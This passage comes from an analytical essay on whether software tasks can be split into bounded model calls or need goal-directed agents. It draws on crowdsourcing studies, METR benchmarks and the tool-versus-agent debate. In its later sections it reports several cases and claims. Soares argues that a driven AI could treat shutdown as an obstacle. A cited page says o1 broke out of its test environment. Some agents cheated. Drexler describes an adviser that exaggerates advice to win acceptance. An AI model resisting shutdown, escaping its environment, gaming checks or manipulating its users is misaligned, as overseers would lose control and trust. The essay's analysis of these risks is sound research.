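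Finally, the outside world may change. If the company's email provider withdraws the interface that the report uses, only the emailing piece needs work, provided the rest of the program doesn't depend on that provider. If a new privacy law forbids sending account numbers by email, even what the program reads from the log may have to change. The disruption therefore depends less on the source of a change than on whether the original division put the changed decision in its own piece, as Parnas recommended.

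### Teams of freelancers with a fixed plan

Some of the best evidence on changing plans comes from crowdsourcing, in which software divides a job among people hired online. Researchers already compare crowdsourcing with language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), for example, reviews 107 papers to find methods that work for both.

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) organised paid experts into *flash teams*, which worked through a preset sequence of stages, each with a stated input, instructions and type of output. One team turned a rough sketch of an idea into a tested software prototype in about a day. A designer drew a simple mock-up, a researcher listed its usability problems, and the designer revised it. A developer then built a working prototype, and the team tested it on users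 and revised it. On projects of this kind, flash teams needed about half the working time of self-managed teams.

The plan included revisions from the start, so everyone knew who would handle the usability researcher's findings, and when, before knowing what they would be. The client could also pause the work, edit the sequence and resume. A fixed workflow can therefore handle a changed requirement if the change fits an existing stage. "Make the failed payments easier to see" would fit a stage called "revise the layout". A request to name the person who can fix each failure would not, because it needs information that no stage collects.

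### Plans that changed 566 times

*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot study in which flash teams kept failing at more open-ended goals because nobody could fully divide the goals in advance. The researchers therefore built *flash organisations*, whose members could change the plan during the work. Any worker could copy the current structure, change its tasks, roles or teams, and send the proposal to the person one level up for approval, much as programmers propose changes to shared code.

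Three leaders from outside the research team each had six weeks to make a product of their own.

| Product | Changes to the plan | One reason for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| App for ambulance crews to send reports ahead to the hospital | 335 | User tests showed that it had to handle more severe injuries, which added 15 tasks |
| Web portal for planning client workshops | 118 | Feedback on a prototype led to a redesign |
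| Storytelling card game with a companion app | 113 | The leaders decided to add the app with about a week left |

Altogether, the organisations changed their plans 566 times while completing 639 tasks. Each made a median of four changes a day. These figures overstate how often the requirements changed, because they include small adjustments, such as giving a late task more time, and a round of hiring after a developer's family emergency.

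Some of the changes were requirements that had been overlooked at the start. Partway through the ambulance project, its leader began to wonder whether the app complied with HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. The law had been in force for years, so someone could have raised it on the first day by asking which privacy rules applied. Compliance would still have added work, because no HIPAA expert was available through the hiring site, so the leader hired a web security engineer to learn the rules.

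All three organisations finished on time, and independent reviewers judged the products acceptable. But Valentine and colleagues set out to show that such work was possible, and did not run the same projects with a fixed plan for comparison. Some workers also felt that the freedom to change things had replaced careful planning, so better preparation might have avoided some of the 566 changes.

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six teams, each with a web development project and a preset workflow. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from adapting the plan when the work required it. The paper argues that sufficiently complex goals always require open-ended adaptation and that static workflows can't provide it. If so, workflow-based crowdsourcing may remain limited in its ability to handle complex work.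 The case studies support the second claim better than the first, which comes from earlier research on organisations. Six teams doing one kind of work also can't show how many software projects need this much adaptation.

Even if the argument is right, it applies to plans fixed at the start and doesn't show that the work resists division into pieces. The Stanford Daily's *Researchers seek more effective crowdsourcing with ‘flash organizations’* quotes Michael Bernstein, an author of all three papers, as saying that complex goals "cannot be predefined and cannot be broken down into thousands of independent parts". The flash organisations are good evidence that people couldn't define the parts beforehand. Yet their members did the work as 639 separate tasks, half of which took about three hours or less. The tasks depended on one another and the list kept changing, but each task had a description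 and stated inputs and outputs.

People revised the list between tasks. Team leads proposed 68% of the changes, ordinary workers 22% and the overall leaders 9%. Replacing the workers with model calls could lose their share of these changes, because a freelancer who thinks the plan is wrong can say so without being asked, but a model that may return only a finished function cannot. A simple solution is to let the model send notes with any concerns about the task, as Cursor's workers did to their planners.

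### Asking for what the client left out

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether coding agents could recover missing information by asking for it. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail, especially code and error messages. An agent then attempted each issue with the full text, with the short text alone, and with the short text and a simulated client it could question. The client, another copy of GPT-4o, had the full issue and a list of the files that needed changes. If neither contained the answer, it said it didn't have the information.

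Every model solved more issues when it could ask questions, by up to 74% compared with the short text alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of its full-text score. The study's figures imply that it solved about 62% of issues after asking and 69% with the full text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered up to 80% of their full-text scores, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 solved so few issues under any condition that their percentages mean little.

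Models did not always use the answers they got. Even after asking which files to change and getting an answer, Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code for them, as though following a routine. It solved 52% of the issues where it had the file locations and 55% of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60% with the locations and 38% without. Neither comparison isolates the effect of having the locations, because each model chose when to ask and may have asked about unusually easy or hard issues.

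The models were worse at noticing that they should ask. In the main experiment, the prompt required them to ask questions, because without that instruction they hardly ever did, even when a lot of information was missing. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues encouraged models to ask only when a request was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete requests from incomplete ones with 89% accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84%. None of the other models did well. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would notice.

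A fixed workflow can easily include a compulsory question. One call lists what is unclear, a script sends the list to the client, and the next call receives the answers. Under the substitution test, most failures to ask are therefore a limit of scaffolding. If a question takes ten minutes of the client's time and a wrong guess causes three hours of rework, asking is worthwhile whenever the answer has more than a one-in-18 chance of preventing that rework. A workflow that always asks will sometimes waste the client's ten minutes, but it doesn't depend on the model to notice a gap. Some gaps appear only after work begins, so the workflow would need to let later calls stop and ask too.

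The experiment's setup favored asking questions in two ways. Real reports that lack information tend to contain more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault than GPT-4o's short versions did, so there may be less to gain from asking about them. The simulated client's requirements were also complete and never changed. Our finance manager could have answered a question about euros just as reliably, but she would have confidently given the wrong answer to "Do you want the totals at the top?"

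Later work looks at which details matter and how to get them. *RealSWE* (2026), which rewrites benchmark issues to resemble what users actually type, found that the behaviour the user wants and the reason for wanting it were particularly valuable details. A form with a question about each might therefore prevent many bad guesses. The reason is likely to stay useful for longer, since it can still guide the work after the requested behaviour changes. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to improve the questions so that they take less of the user's time. *HiL-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they need help, and *SWE-Clar* (2026) extends the problem to new software that a client has described incompletely.

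### Requests that arrive one after another

Testing how a worker handles a change of mind like the finance manager's requires a benchmark with several rounds, in which the worker delivers something and then receives a further request. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) cites two recent examples. EvoCode-Bench evaluates coding agents over repeated interactions, and Asuka-Bench combines vague requests with several rounds of refinement.

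A low score on such a benchmark could have at least two causes. One is that an earlier design decision makes a later change harder. For example, an agent might write the morning report as one long function that reads the log, adds up the payments and lays out the page. This passes every test in the first round. When the manager asks for a list of failures instead, the agent understands the request and chooses a sensible next step, but it has to untangle its own code and may break the part that reads the log. Another possible cause is that the agent misreads the new request, even if its code is well organised.

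To separate these causes, researchers could replace the agent's code with the same well-structured version before each new request. If the agent's score recovered, its main problem was its own earlier code. They could also compare an agent that manages all the rounds with a person who reads each new request and sends out bounded calls. If both did equally well starting from the same code, changing requirements would justify replanning between rounds, but not having a model do it.

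### Replanning between bounded calls

A client or engineer is often well placed to replan, because many requirement changes come from people. The finance manager, for example, has to look at the report before she can change her mind about it. At that point someone is already paying attention to the job, and one piece is finished and the next hasn't begun. Changes in the outside world don't always come at such a convenient time, but a script can watch for the ones somebody has foreseen, such as a notice that the email interface is closing.

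Short pieces also limit the damage from a change. Suppose a job takes eight hours of work, and the engineer spends six minutes after each piece checking whether anything has changed. One change arrives during the day and spoils whichever piece is under way. With one-hour pieces, she spends 48 minutes on checks and loses an hour of work. If she hands over the whole job as one piece, she spends only six minutes checking but may lose all eight hours. Pieces of 15 minutes would require more than three hours of checks. In this example, frequent changes are a reason not to leave any worker alone for long, including an agent that doesn't hear about the changes until it finishes.

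The method adds more time as changes become more frequent. If eight changes arrive during the day, the best length for a piece falls to about 20 minutes, and the checks and spoiled work add roughly five hours to the original eight hours of work. An agent that received every change directly could save most of the checking time. It would still lose some work, and someone would still have to decide what the company wants.

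The flash organisations reached this limit when they began fixing bugs. Updating the official task list for every bug was more trouble than it was worth, so workers found, claimed and fixed bugs as they went, talking to each other in real time. They needed less planning because the next step was usually obvious. For changes that small, a loop that takes the next bug from a list might be enough. Replanning between calls is least practical when changes are both frequent and large, because each one raises a new question about what to do and there is no time to ask a person.

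The person's attention can also run out. *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reviews what programmers have written about systems that start coding agents automatically. Some of these programmers complain that agents working overnight propose more changes than a team can review, and that approval then becomes a "rubber stamp". These are anecdotes, but they suggest that having a person between calls doesn't help much if that person no longer reads the agents' output.

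People may not recognise a subtle change as a change to the requirements. Suppose a colleague mentions that in June the company will start paying suppliers in Japan. He is only sharing news, but the report will now need a third currency, and "overnight" will no longer mean the same hours for all its readers. A script could send each new message to a model with the current plan and ask whether the message affects the plan. This bounded call would probably catch this example.

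Checks written before a requirement changed can also hide the change. Lulla and colleagues quote one practitioner's warning that a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", which may not be the goal behind it. Suppose a manager asks for totals to be removed from the top of a report, but an automated test still requires them there. A loop that runs until the tests pass will put them back, and an agent that trusts the test could do the same. When a requirement changes, someone has to check whether the tests are obsolete too.

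The most difficult changes are spread over many requests. Over several months, the finance manager might ask for a phone number beside each failed payment, then a note of who called the supplier, then a reminder to call again. Each request is small and clear enough for a bounded call to handle. By the twentieth, the morning report has become a poor version of a supplier complaint system that the company could have bought. Comparing each request with the current plan wouldn't reveal this, because each one fits the plan at the time. A meeting every few months about what the report is now for might reveal it, and whoever calls it doesn't have to write any of the code.

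## Do these properties predict where AI systems fail?

If these properties make software work hard to divide, one might expect AI systems to fail more often on tasks that have them. Checking this requires many tasks, several models and an estimate of how hard each task should be. METR has all three because it times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents.

Its main measure is the *50% time horizon*. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon should complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks much faster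 than people do.

In the spring of 2026, the best models exceeded the range that METR's time-horizon tasks can measure reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page tracking the results, has carried a notice since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Estimates of shorter horizons are also imprecise. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

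Length also leaves a lot unexplained. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. Different models also tend to do better or worse than length predicts on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models after allowing for length, so something besides length makes certain tasks hard for models in general.

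### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues tested one possible predictor of AI failure, which they called messiness. They listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for AI than their own tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each task had, and the number of marks was the task's messiness score. Six of the features are similar to the properties that may prevent work from being divided into tool-sized pieces.

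| Factor | A task has it if | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|
| Not easily resettable | The agent can't easily restore the starting state unless it planned for this | Irreversible side effects |
| Irreversible mistakes available | A fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the best possible score during the first half of the work | Irreversible side effects |
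| Dynamic environment | Things that matter to success keep changing even if the agent does nothing | Hidden state |
| Information seeking | The agent has to find out facts that nobody would expect it to know, for example by probing an unfamiliar system | Hidden state, need for experiments |
| Unclear scoring | The instructions leave out enough about the scoring to create real doubt about what to do | Changing requirements, loosely |
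| Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with other agents or services as they run, or manage several live processes at once | Coupled tasks, loosely |

Two other factors concern experiments. The agent may have a limited resource, such as a fixed number of queries, and it may be difficult to tell whether the agent's own action caused an effect. In the payments export, for example, extra log entries might slow the program enough to change which database locks it encounters, so the engineer would be studying a slightly different failure from the one she wanted to explain.

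None of the 16 factors covers long dependency chains or knowledge that is hard to hand over. METR also designed these tasks to need little background, unlike the internal issues on which its contractors took much longer than its maintainers. No task requires back-and-forth with a person, so an agent never has to cope with a client who changes her mind.

### What the messiness scores predicted

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, so a lot of real work is probably messier than any task they tested.

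On the HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. If two tasks take people equally long but one scores 2 and the other 6, the models' success rate would be about 32 percentage points lower on the messier task. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained (an R² of 0.251).

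This is a sizeable effect, but we can't tell which factors produced it. A task gets one point each for allowing irreversible mistakes and for requiring the agent to modify its own code, although only the first has much to do with dividing work. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks were messy. If the fitted curve overestimated success on long tasks in general, some of that error would look like an effect of messiness.

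Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose factors that seemed to matter to the models of the day and that they expected to make tasks harder. The scores may therefore exaggerate the link between these factors and failure, and they may work less well for much older or newer models. Their experiment with scrambled file names also showed that a change can slow people down without hurting a model's performance.

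Models improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The messier tasks remained harder, but the similar improvement suggests that they did not require an ability that agents of this kind lack.

In records of failed runs, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model but only 2 of 32 by o1. Another 16 of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it. These are all failures of iteration, which a program can reduce without any change to the model. It can refuse to rerun a command that keeps failing, and it can reject an answer until the agent has run a check.

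### A second attempt with newer models

In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's tasks and run records looked for the properties that make tasks unusually easy or hard for current agents. The researcher placed GPT-5.4 inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to grade the task on about 25 mostly yes-or-no factors. Several of them describe how well a task divides:

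- **Short subtasks.** The longest subtask would take an expert less than 5% of the time for the whole task.
- **Parallel work.** A team of experts could finish in less than a tenth of the time one expert would need.
- **Easy handover.** Experts could complete the task in turns, each working for only a tenth of the time it normally takes.
- **Cheap reset.** The agent can't reach a state that is hard to recover from.
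- **No backtracking.** The agent is unlikely to have to abandon a partly working solution for a fundamentally different one.

The researcher then compared these grades with the results of four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6). The researcher measured each task's difficulty as the gap between the success rate predicted from its length and the rate the models achieved.

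The comparison found almost no evidence that these properties predict where AI systems fail. Only one preregistered factor reached statistical significance in the expected direction. That factor was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. One of the three factors the researcher had picked as most promising showed the opposite of the expected relationship.

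The researcher blames the method and the data more than the hypotheses. All the tasks were software tasks that a program can grade, which leaves out most of the variety in real work. Some of the definitions were vague, and a yes-or-no grade is crude for something like ease of handover. Models that cheated scored zero, even on tasks they might have solved honestly. The human times were imprecise, and several overlapping factors may matter at once. The researcher still thinks agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and guesses that the most important factors are how closely a task resembles the model's training and whether the agent can improve its solution in small, measurable steps.

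A ceiling on the scores may also have hidden some effects. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks that take people between 16 minutes and about an hour. No property could lower the success rate much on those tasks, so most of the useful information had to come from the few longer tasks.

GPT-5.4 could explore a task but did not see a reference solution, so it had to predict whether the task would require backtracking. That need is often apparent only after an approach fails. An engineer looking at the payments export on the first morning might have graded it "no backtracking" because she had three plausible causes and a way to test each. She would have changed her mind after using the log to rule out all three.

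The null result weakens the case for treating any one of these properties as a reliable sign that an agent will fail, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. Kwa and colleagues had warned that their factors might predict less about newer models, and adding up 16 noisy marks can reveal a pattern that no single mark shows.

### MirrorCode, a test with long tasks and exact answers

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has very long tasks but few of the other properties. An agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, compression tools and bioinformatics software. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on tests, some of which the agent never sees. As in the Bun port, an existing program defines the correct behavior, and the requirements don't change.

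*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented its preliminary results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led the finished benchmark with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs.

METR has suggested two reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own time-horizon tasks. MirrorCode's specification is precise and easy to check against, and AI companies may already train their models on similar work. The first reason supports the idea that these properties matter more than task length. The second would produce the same scores even if the properties didn't matter. Researchers could test which reason is right by giving agents the same programs with a vaguer specification and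 fewer tests. Training on similar programs would help equally in both versions, so a large drop in success would suggest that the specification explains the higher scores.

METR had hoped MirrorCode would supply the longer tasks that its time-horizon measure lacks. In a reply to the April post, a METR staff member wrote that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative than hoped, and that models seemed to have solved part of it before it was finished.

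### Why results from agents alone can't answer the question

Kwa and colleagues ran every HCAST and RE-Bench task in an agent loop, and the newer models in the 2026 analysis also worked as agents. These results can show which tasks are hard for agents, but a hard task may still be easy to divide. The invented figures below show how misleading it could be to treat difficulty as a measure of whether a task can be divided.

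| Tasks | Solved by an agent loop | Solved by a fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Without the property | 80% | 75% |
| With a property that makes each step harder | 60% | 55% |
| With a property that makes an agent loop necessary | 80% | 20% |

In the second row, the agent's success rate falls by 20 points, and a study that measured only agents would find that the property matters. But the fixed workflow is still only five points behind, so the work is no harder to divide. In the third row, the same study would find no effect because agents do as well as ever, even though the fixed workflow now fails on most of the tasks. The lack of signal in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a property that makes agent loops essential, provided that agents handle it well.

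METR's choice of tasks also makes differences in divisibility harder to see. It wants each task to be a coherent unit that people can't trivially split into independent pieces, so it counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This is a sensible way to measure task length, but it excludes many of the most easily divided jobs. A long sequence of routine steps, such as the chain of database upgrades, could still qualify.

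METR has compared different scaffolds, but all of them were agent loops. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct: it uses an adviser, proposes several actions at each step and votes on which to take. Neither commercial product did significantly better than the METR scaffold it was compared with, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

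Some of these runs were less adaptive than the term "agent loop" suggests. In one, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that limited the number of queries to a function, it several times used up most of them with a script that didn't print the results. The agent could have chosen each query after seeing the previous answer, but it committed to a batch in advance and got no information from it. To find out what a task requires, researchers need to control when the model makes its choices as well as which product it runs in.

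### An experiment with four arrangements

A better experiment would give one model the same tasks in four arrangements: a fixed workflow, the same workflow with a programmed loop, a person choosing the steps, and an agent loop. The engineer who writes the workflow could read each task but not its solution. The person choosing the steps would write requests but no code.

All four would have the same tools and budget for model calls. The fixed workflow could use any leftover budget to generate extra candidate solutions, as Agentless does. The researchers would have to record human hours separately and limit them, because an engineer who spends two days writing a workflow for a two-hour task may be solving the task in advance.

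Each task would come in two versions that differ in one property. In one version of the payments export, the log would already record disk activity, and in the other the worker would have to think to add that. One version of a migration would allow unlimited restores and the other none. To test changing requirements, the client could replace the specification halfway through one version. Messy tasks also tend to be long, so using the same job for both versions would keep the effect of messiness separate from that of length. The researchers would then look for arrangements that do well without the property and badly with it.

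| Result when the property is present | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The fixed workflow does about as well as the rest | Someone can divide the work in advance |
| The fixed workflow falls behind, but the programmed loop keeps up | The task needs a loop |
| Only the person and the agent loop do well | The task needs goal-directed choice, which either can supply |
| Only the person does well | The model is bad at choosing steps |
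| Only the agent loop does well | The person is too slow or misses details, or the model's training favours agent loops |
| All four do badly | The model can't do one of the steps, or nobody can get the necessary facts |

With 100 tasks in two versions, the experiment would take 800 runs for each property. If about half the runs succeed, the estimate of how much a property widens the gap between two arrangements would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect the effect of the invented property that makes an agent loop necessary, which widens the gap from 5 points to 60, but not precise enough to detect a change of 10 points.

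The most labour-intensive part would be the 200 runs for each property in which a person chooses the steps. If each run takes two hours, one property needs 400 hours of skilled work and six need 2,400, plus the time spent writing workflows. Kwa and colleagues collected 2,529 hours of human attempts for their study, so an organisation like METR could manage this amount of work. The experiment also wouldn't require measuring how long a person takes to do each task unaided, because it compares arrangements on the same tasks. Getting those timings has been one of the main obstacles to adding longer tasks to METR's collection.

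A smaller pilot could start with tasks on which the agent always succeeds, such as the one-third of two-hour tasks that GPT-5 never fails. The model can evidently do every step of those tasks when it chooses the steps itself. If a carefully written workflow with the same budget kept failing on some of them, even with a programmed loop added, those tasks would be the best candidates for work that nobody can divide in advance.

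## Does work that needs feedback need a goal-directed system?

If a person choosing each step and a model in an agent loop both succeed where a fixed workflow fails, somebody has to choose the steps, but it needn't be an AI system. Debates about whether capable AI can remain a tool often run three claims together:

- The *feedback claim* is that later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.
- The *choice claim* is that someone has to choose the next step from options that nobody listed beforehand.
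- The *single-system claim* is that this someone has to be one AI system, which pursues the goal from start to finish.

Work can need feedback without requiring anyone to make choices while it runs. Suppose the payments export sends a nightly file of 8,000 payments to a bank whose server rejects large files but doesn't state its limit. If the server rejects the file, a script can split it in half, try again and keep halving until the server accepts the parts. The work needs feedback because nobody knows whether a file is small enough until the server replies. But the programmer wrote the halving rule in advance, so nobody has to choose anything during the night.

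Finding out that another team's backup was slowing the disk did require choice, because nobody had listed "compare the failure times with the backup schedule" as a step. The engineer chose that step, and models could have done bounded parts of the work, such as extracting the times from the log. After noticing the slow disk, she could also have handed the work over by leaving a note for a colleague, who would then have chosen the next step.

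The single-system claim therefore needs separate support. An AI may have to make the choices if they come too fast for a person. The same worker may have to do the whole task if what it learns is too hard to pass on, as Naur believed a programmer's understanding was. A task can need feedback without meeting either condition.

### A tool that recommends and an agent that acts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that even very capable AI could remain a tool. His example, repeated in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice.

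Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the calculation, including the likely results and other good options, while an agent carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a tool instead of an agent.

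For the export, such a tool could recommend checking the backup schedule and show the other options it had evaluated. The engineer would run the check and give the tool the result. Karnofsky's tool can therefore be used for work that needs both feedback and choice. But the engineer may need a new recommendation after every result, which the comparison with Google Maps obscures because a driver can follow one set of directions for an hour.

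Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools both economically and in intelligence. They would have an economic advantage because people want tasks done rather than advice on how to do them, and waiting for a person to approve each action slows the work down. They would be more intelligent because a system that has learned to choose actions can also choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiment to try next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the participants of a fixed-size trial. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that human games had never reached.

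Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool, and do better when actions help. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

Many of Branwen's examples support only the feedback claim. He counts it as a kind of agency when a neural network spends more computation on difficult parts of its input, or when a program tries out learning rates and keeps the best. In both cases the designers had already fixed the range of options. The proof also doesn't establish how large an agent's advantage will be on a particular job. Real agents, such as OpenCode with no limit on its test runs, don't always hold back when they should.

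*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, the plan may well be to use the AI itself as an agent, because the AI is the most capable resource its owner has. For example, the tool might advise the engineer to let it query the database all night and choose each query itself. That could be good advice, but she can refuse it. People might choose to abandon tools for this reason, but that doesn't mean the repair requires an agent.

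### Long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, considers jobs such as novel large-scale engineering projects, where surprises keep upsetting the plans. To finish such a project, a worker has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to the same target. If every obstacle changed the worker's target, it would rarely reach the original one.

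Soares says that a system with this ability "wants" the outcome in a behaviourist sense, which describes what the system does and makes no claim about its feelings or internal workings. He treats wanting as a matter of degree. OpenAI similarly concluded that no sharp line separates agents from other systems. It defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptively achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision.

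The conclusion matters to Soares because a system may pursue a target its makers didn't intend. A system very good at getting around obstacles could then treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. A reader's review of Soares's post lists three possible ways to avoid this. The system could care more about acting with integrity than about finishing the task, its developers could build its motivation so that it doesn't lead to such behaviour in new situations, or people could stay in the loop.

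This is a convincing argument for the choice claim, because nobody could write down a response to every surprise in a long project. It is a weaker argument for the single-system claim. An engineer who makes bounded calls to models also keeps returning to the broken export, so she and the models together "want" the repair in Soares's sense, even if no model does by itself. The script that halves the payments file also meets the definition to a very small degree, because it delivers the payments despite one kind of obstacle.

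*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some evidence that adaptability matters. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench. The result is preliminary, and generally better models would probably score higher on both. Neither test measures whether a model keeps pursuing a goal after someone tells it to stop, the behaviour that worries Soares.

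*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This claim is about what training produces, so it leaves open whether the work requires a goal-directed system. If the claim is right, an engineer who asks for a tool might get an agent, even for a job that a tool could have done.

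AI companies give developers more modest advice. Anthropic's developer guide recommends starting with a single model call and suggests agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. This is a practical reason to let a model choose the steps, but it doesn't rule out having a person or a series of separate models choose them.

### Drexler's separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could do work as broad as engineering design or biomedical research, but denies that this would take an agent with a broad goal. In his model, many AI services each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. For engineering design, one service discusses the client's wishes and another turns them into a formal specification. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results, and the client can revise the objectives along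 the way. No service has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some general state of the world.

Drexler points out that human engineers organise design in much the same way. A single agent would still have to do all of these tasks, but out of sight. He also considers human oversight a useful part of the work, even if it slows the work down, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them.

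Drexler and Soares draw opposite lessons from biology. Soares is not surprised that evolution gave humans goals that they keep pursuing despite setbacks, since such goals help people achieve things. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, responds that every intelligence we have known arose through evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. The human example shows that persistent goals are one way to get long projects done, but not that they are the only way.

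Drexler has also proposed a version for language models, in which some models produce varied proposals, others criticise them and others carry out the chosen one. *Role Architectures* similarly gives each model short tasks with set inputs and a set range of actions. In the payments export, one call could suggest causes, a second could look for evidence against each, and a script could run whichever query the engineer approved. The call that suggests causes still makes a goal-directed choice, but that choice ends with the call.

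An adviser that can't act on its own advice can still be dishonest. Suppose repair A would save the company ten hours a month and the engineer has a 50% chance of accepting it, while repair B would save six hours and has a 90% chance. If developers train the adviser to maximise the hours actually saved, A scores 5 on average and B scores 5.4. The adviser would recommend B, or exaggerate A's benefits until the engineer accepted it. Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen if the person followed it. A then scores 10 and B scores 6, and persuading the engineer no longer raises either score. He warns that competition may still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

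Drexler shows how separate services could do the work, but he doesn't measure how well they would do it. That depends heavily on what information passes between them. A critic that receives the suggested cause without the odd log entry behind it may reject the right answer. The reviewers in the Bun port benefited from seeing less, but they were checking finished code rather than a guess about an unexplained fault.

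### Agent work that becomes ordinary code

Some of the work that companies now give to agents requires no choice. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes one such job at his company, Imprint, where programmers posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for review. A model with tools read the last ten messages, looked up each proposed change and marked those already merged into the main code. But it sometimes marked unmerged changes, and then no one reviewed them.

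Larson's team added a way for ordinary Python code to decide which tools to call, and the code can still call a model for a particular step. The team still starts every workflow with a model in charge, and rewrites it as code if it proves too unreliable or slow. Larson reports that Claude Code can almost always do the rewrite in one attempt. He gives no error rates, and this is one company's experience. Still, the original prompt had already listed every step, so the job never needed an agent loop. Counting the agents in use would therefore overstate how much work needs them.

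Investigations can also turn into rules. The first time the backup slows the export, the engineer has to discover the connection. By the third time, she can write a script that delays the export until any running backup finishes. She needed goal-directed choice only while the pattern was unknown. A company could move a lot of agent work into code this way, but only if most of its faults recur.

Other programmers are handing over more of the choices. Lulla and colleagues describe "loop engineering", in which a developer designs a system that decides what to ask a coding agent next. They found autonomous agent loops in 217 of 36,710 open-source repositories, or about 0.6%. Their method could miss loops that developers run from outside the repository, and private companies may use loops more. They found no systematic evidence of the claimed benefits in the practitioners' writings they reviewed.

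### Two hundred decisions with a five-minute wait

Suppose repairing the export takes 200 decisions, and the model waits five minutes for a person to make each one. The waiting adds 16.7 hours, or about two working days. This slows the repair but doesn't prevent it, and the delay may well be acceptable for a fault that appears once a week.

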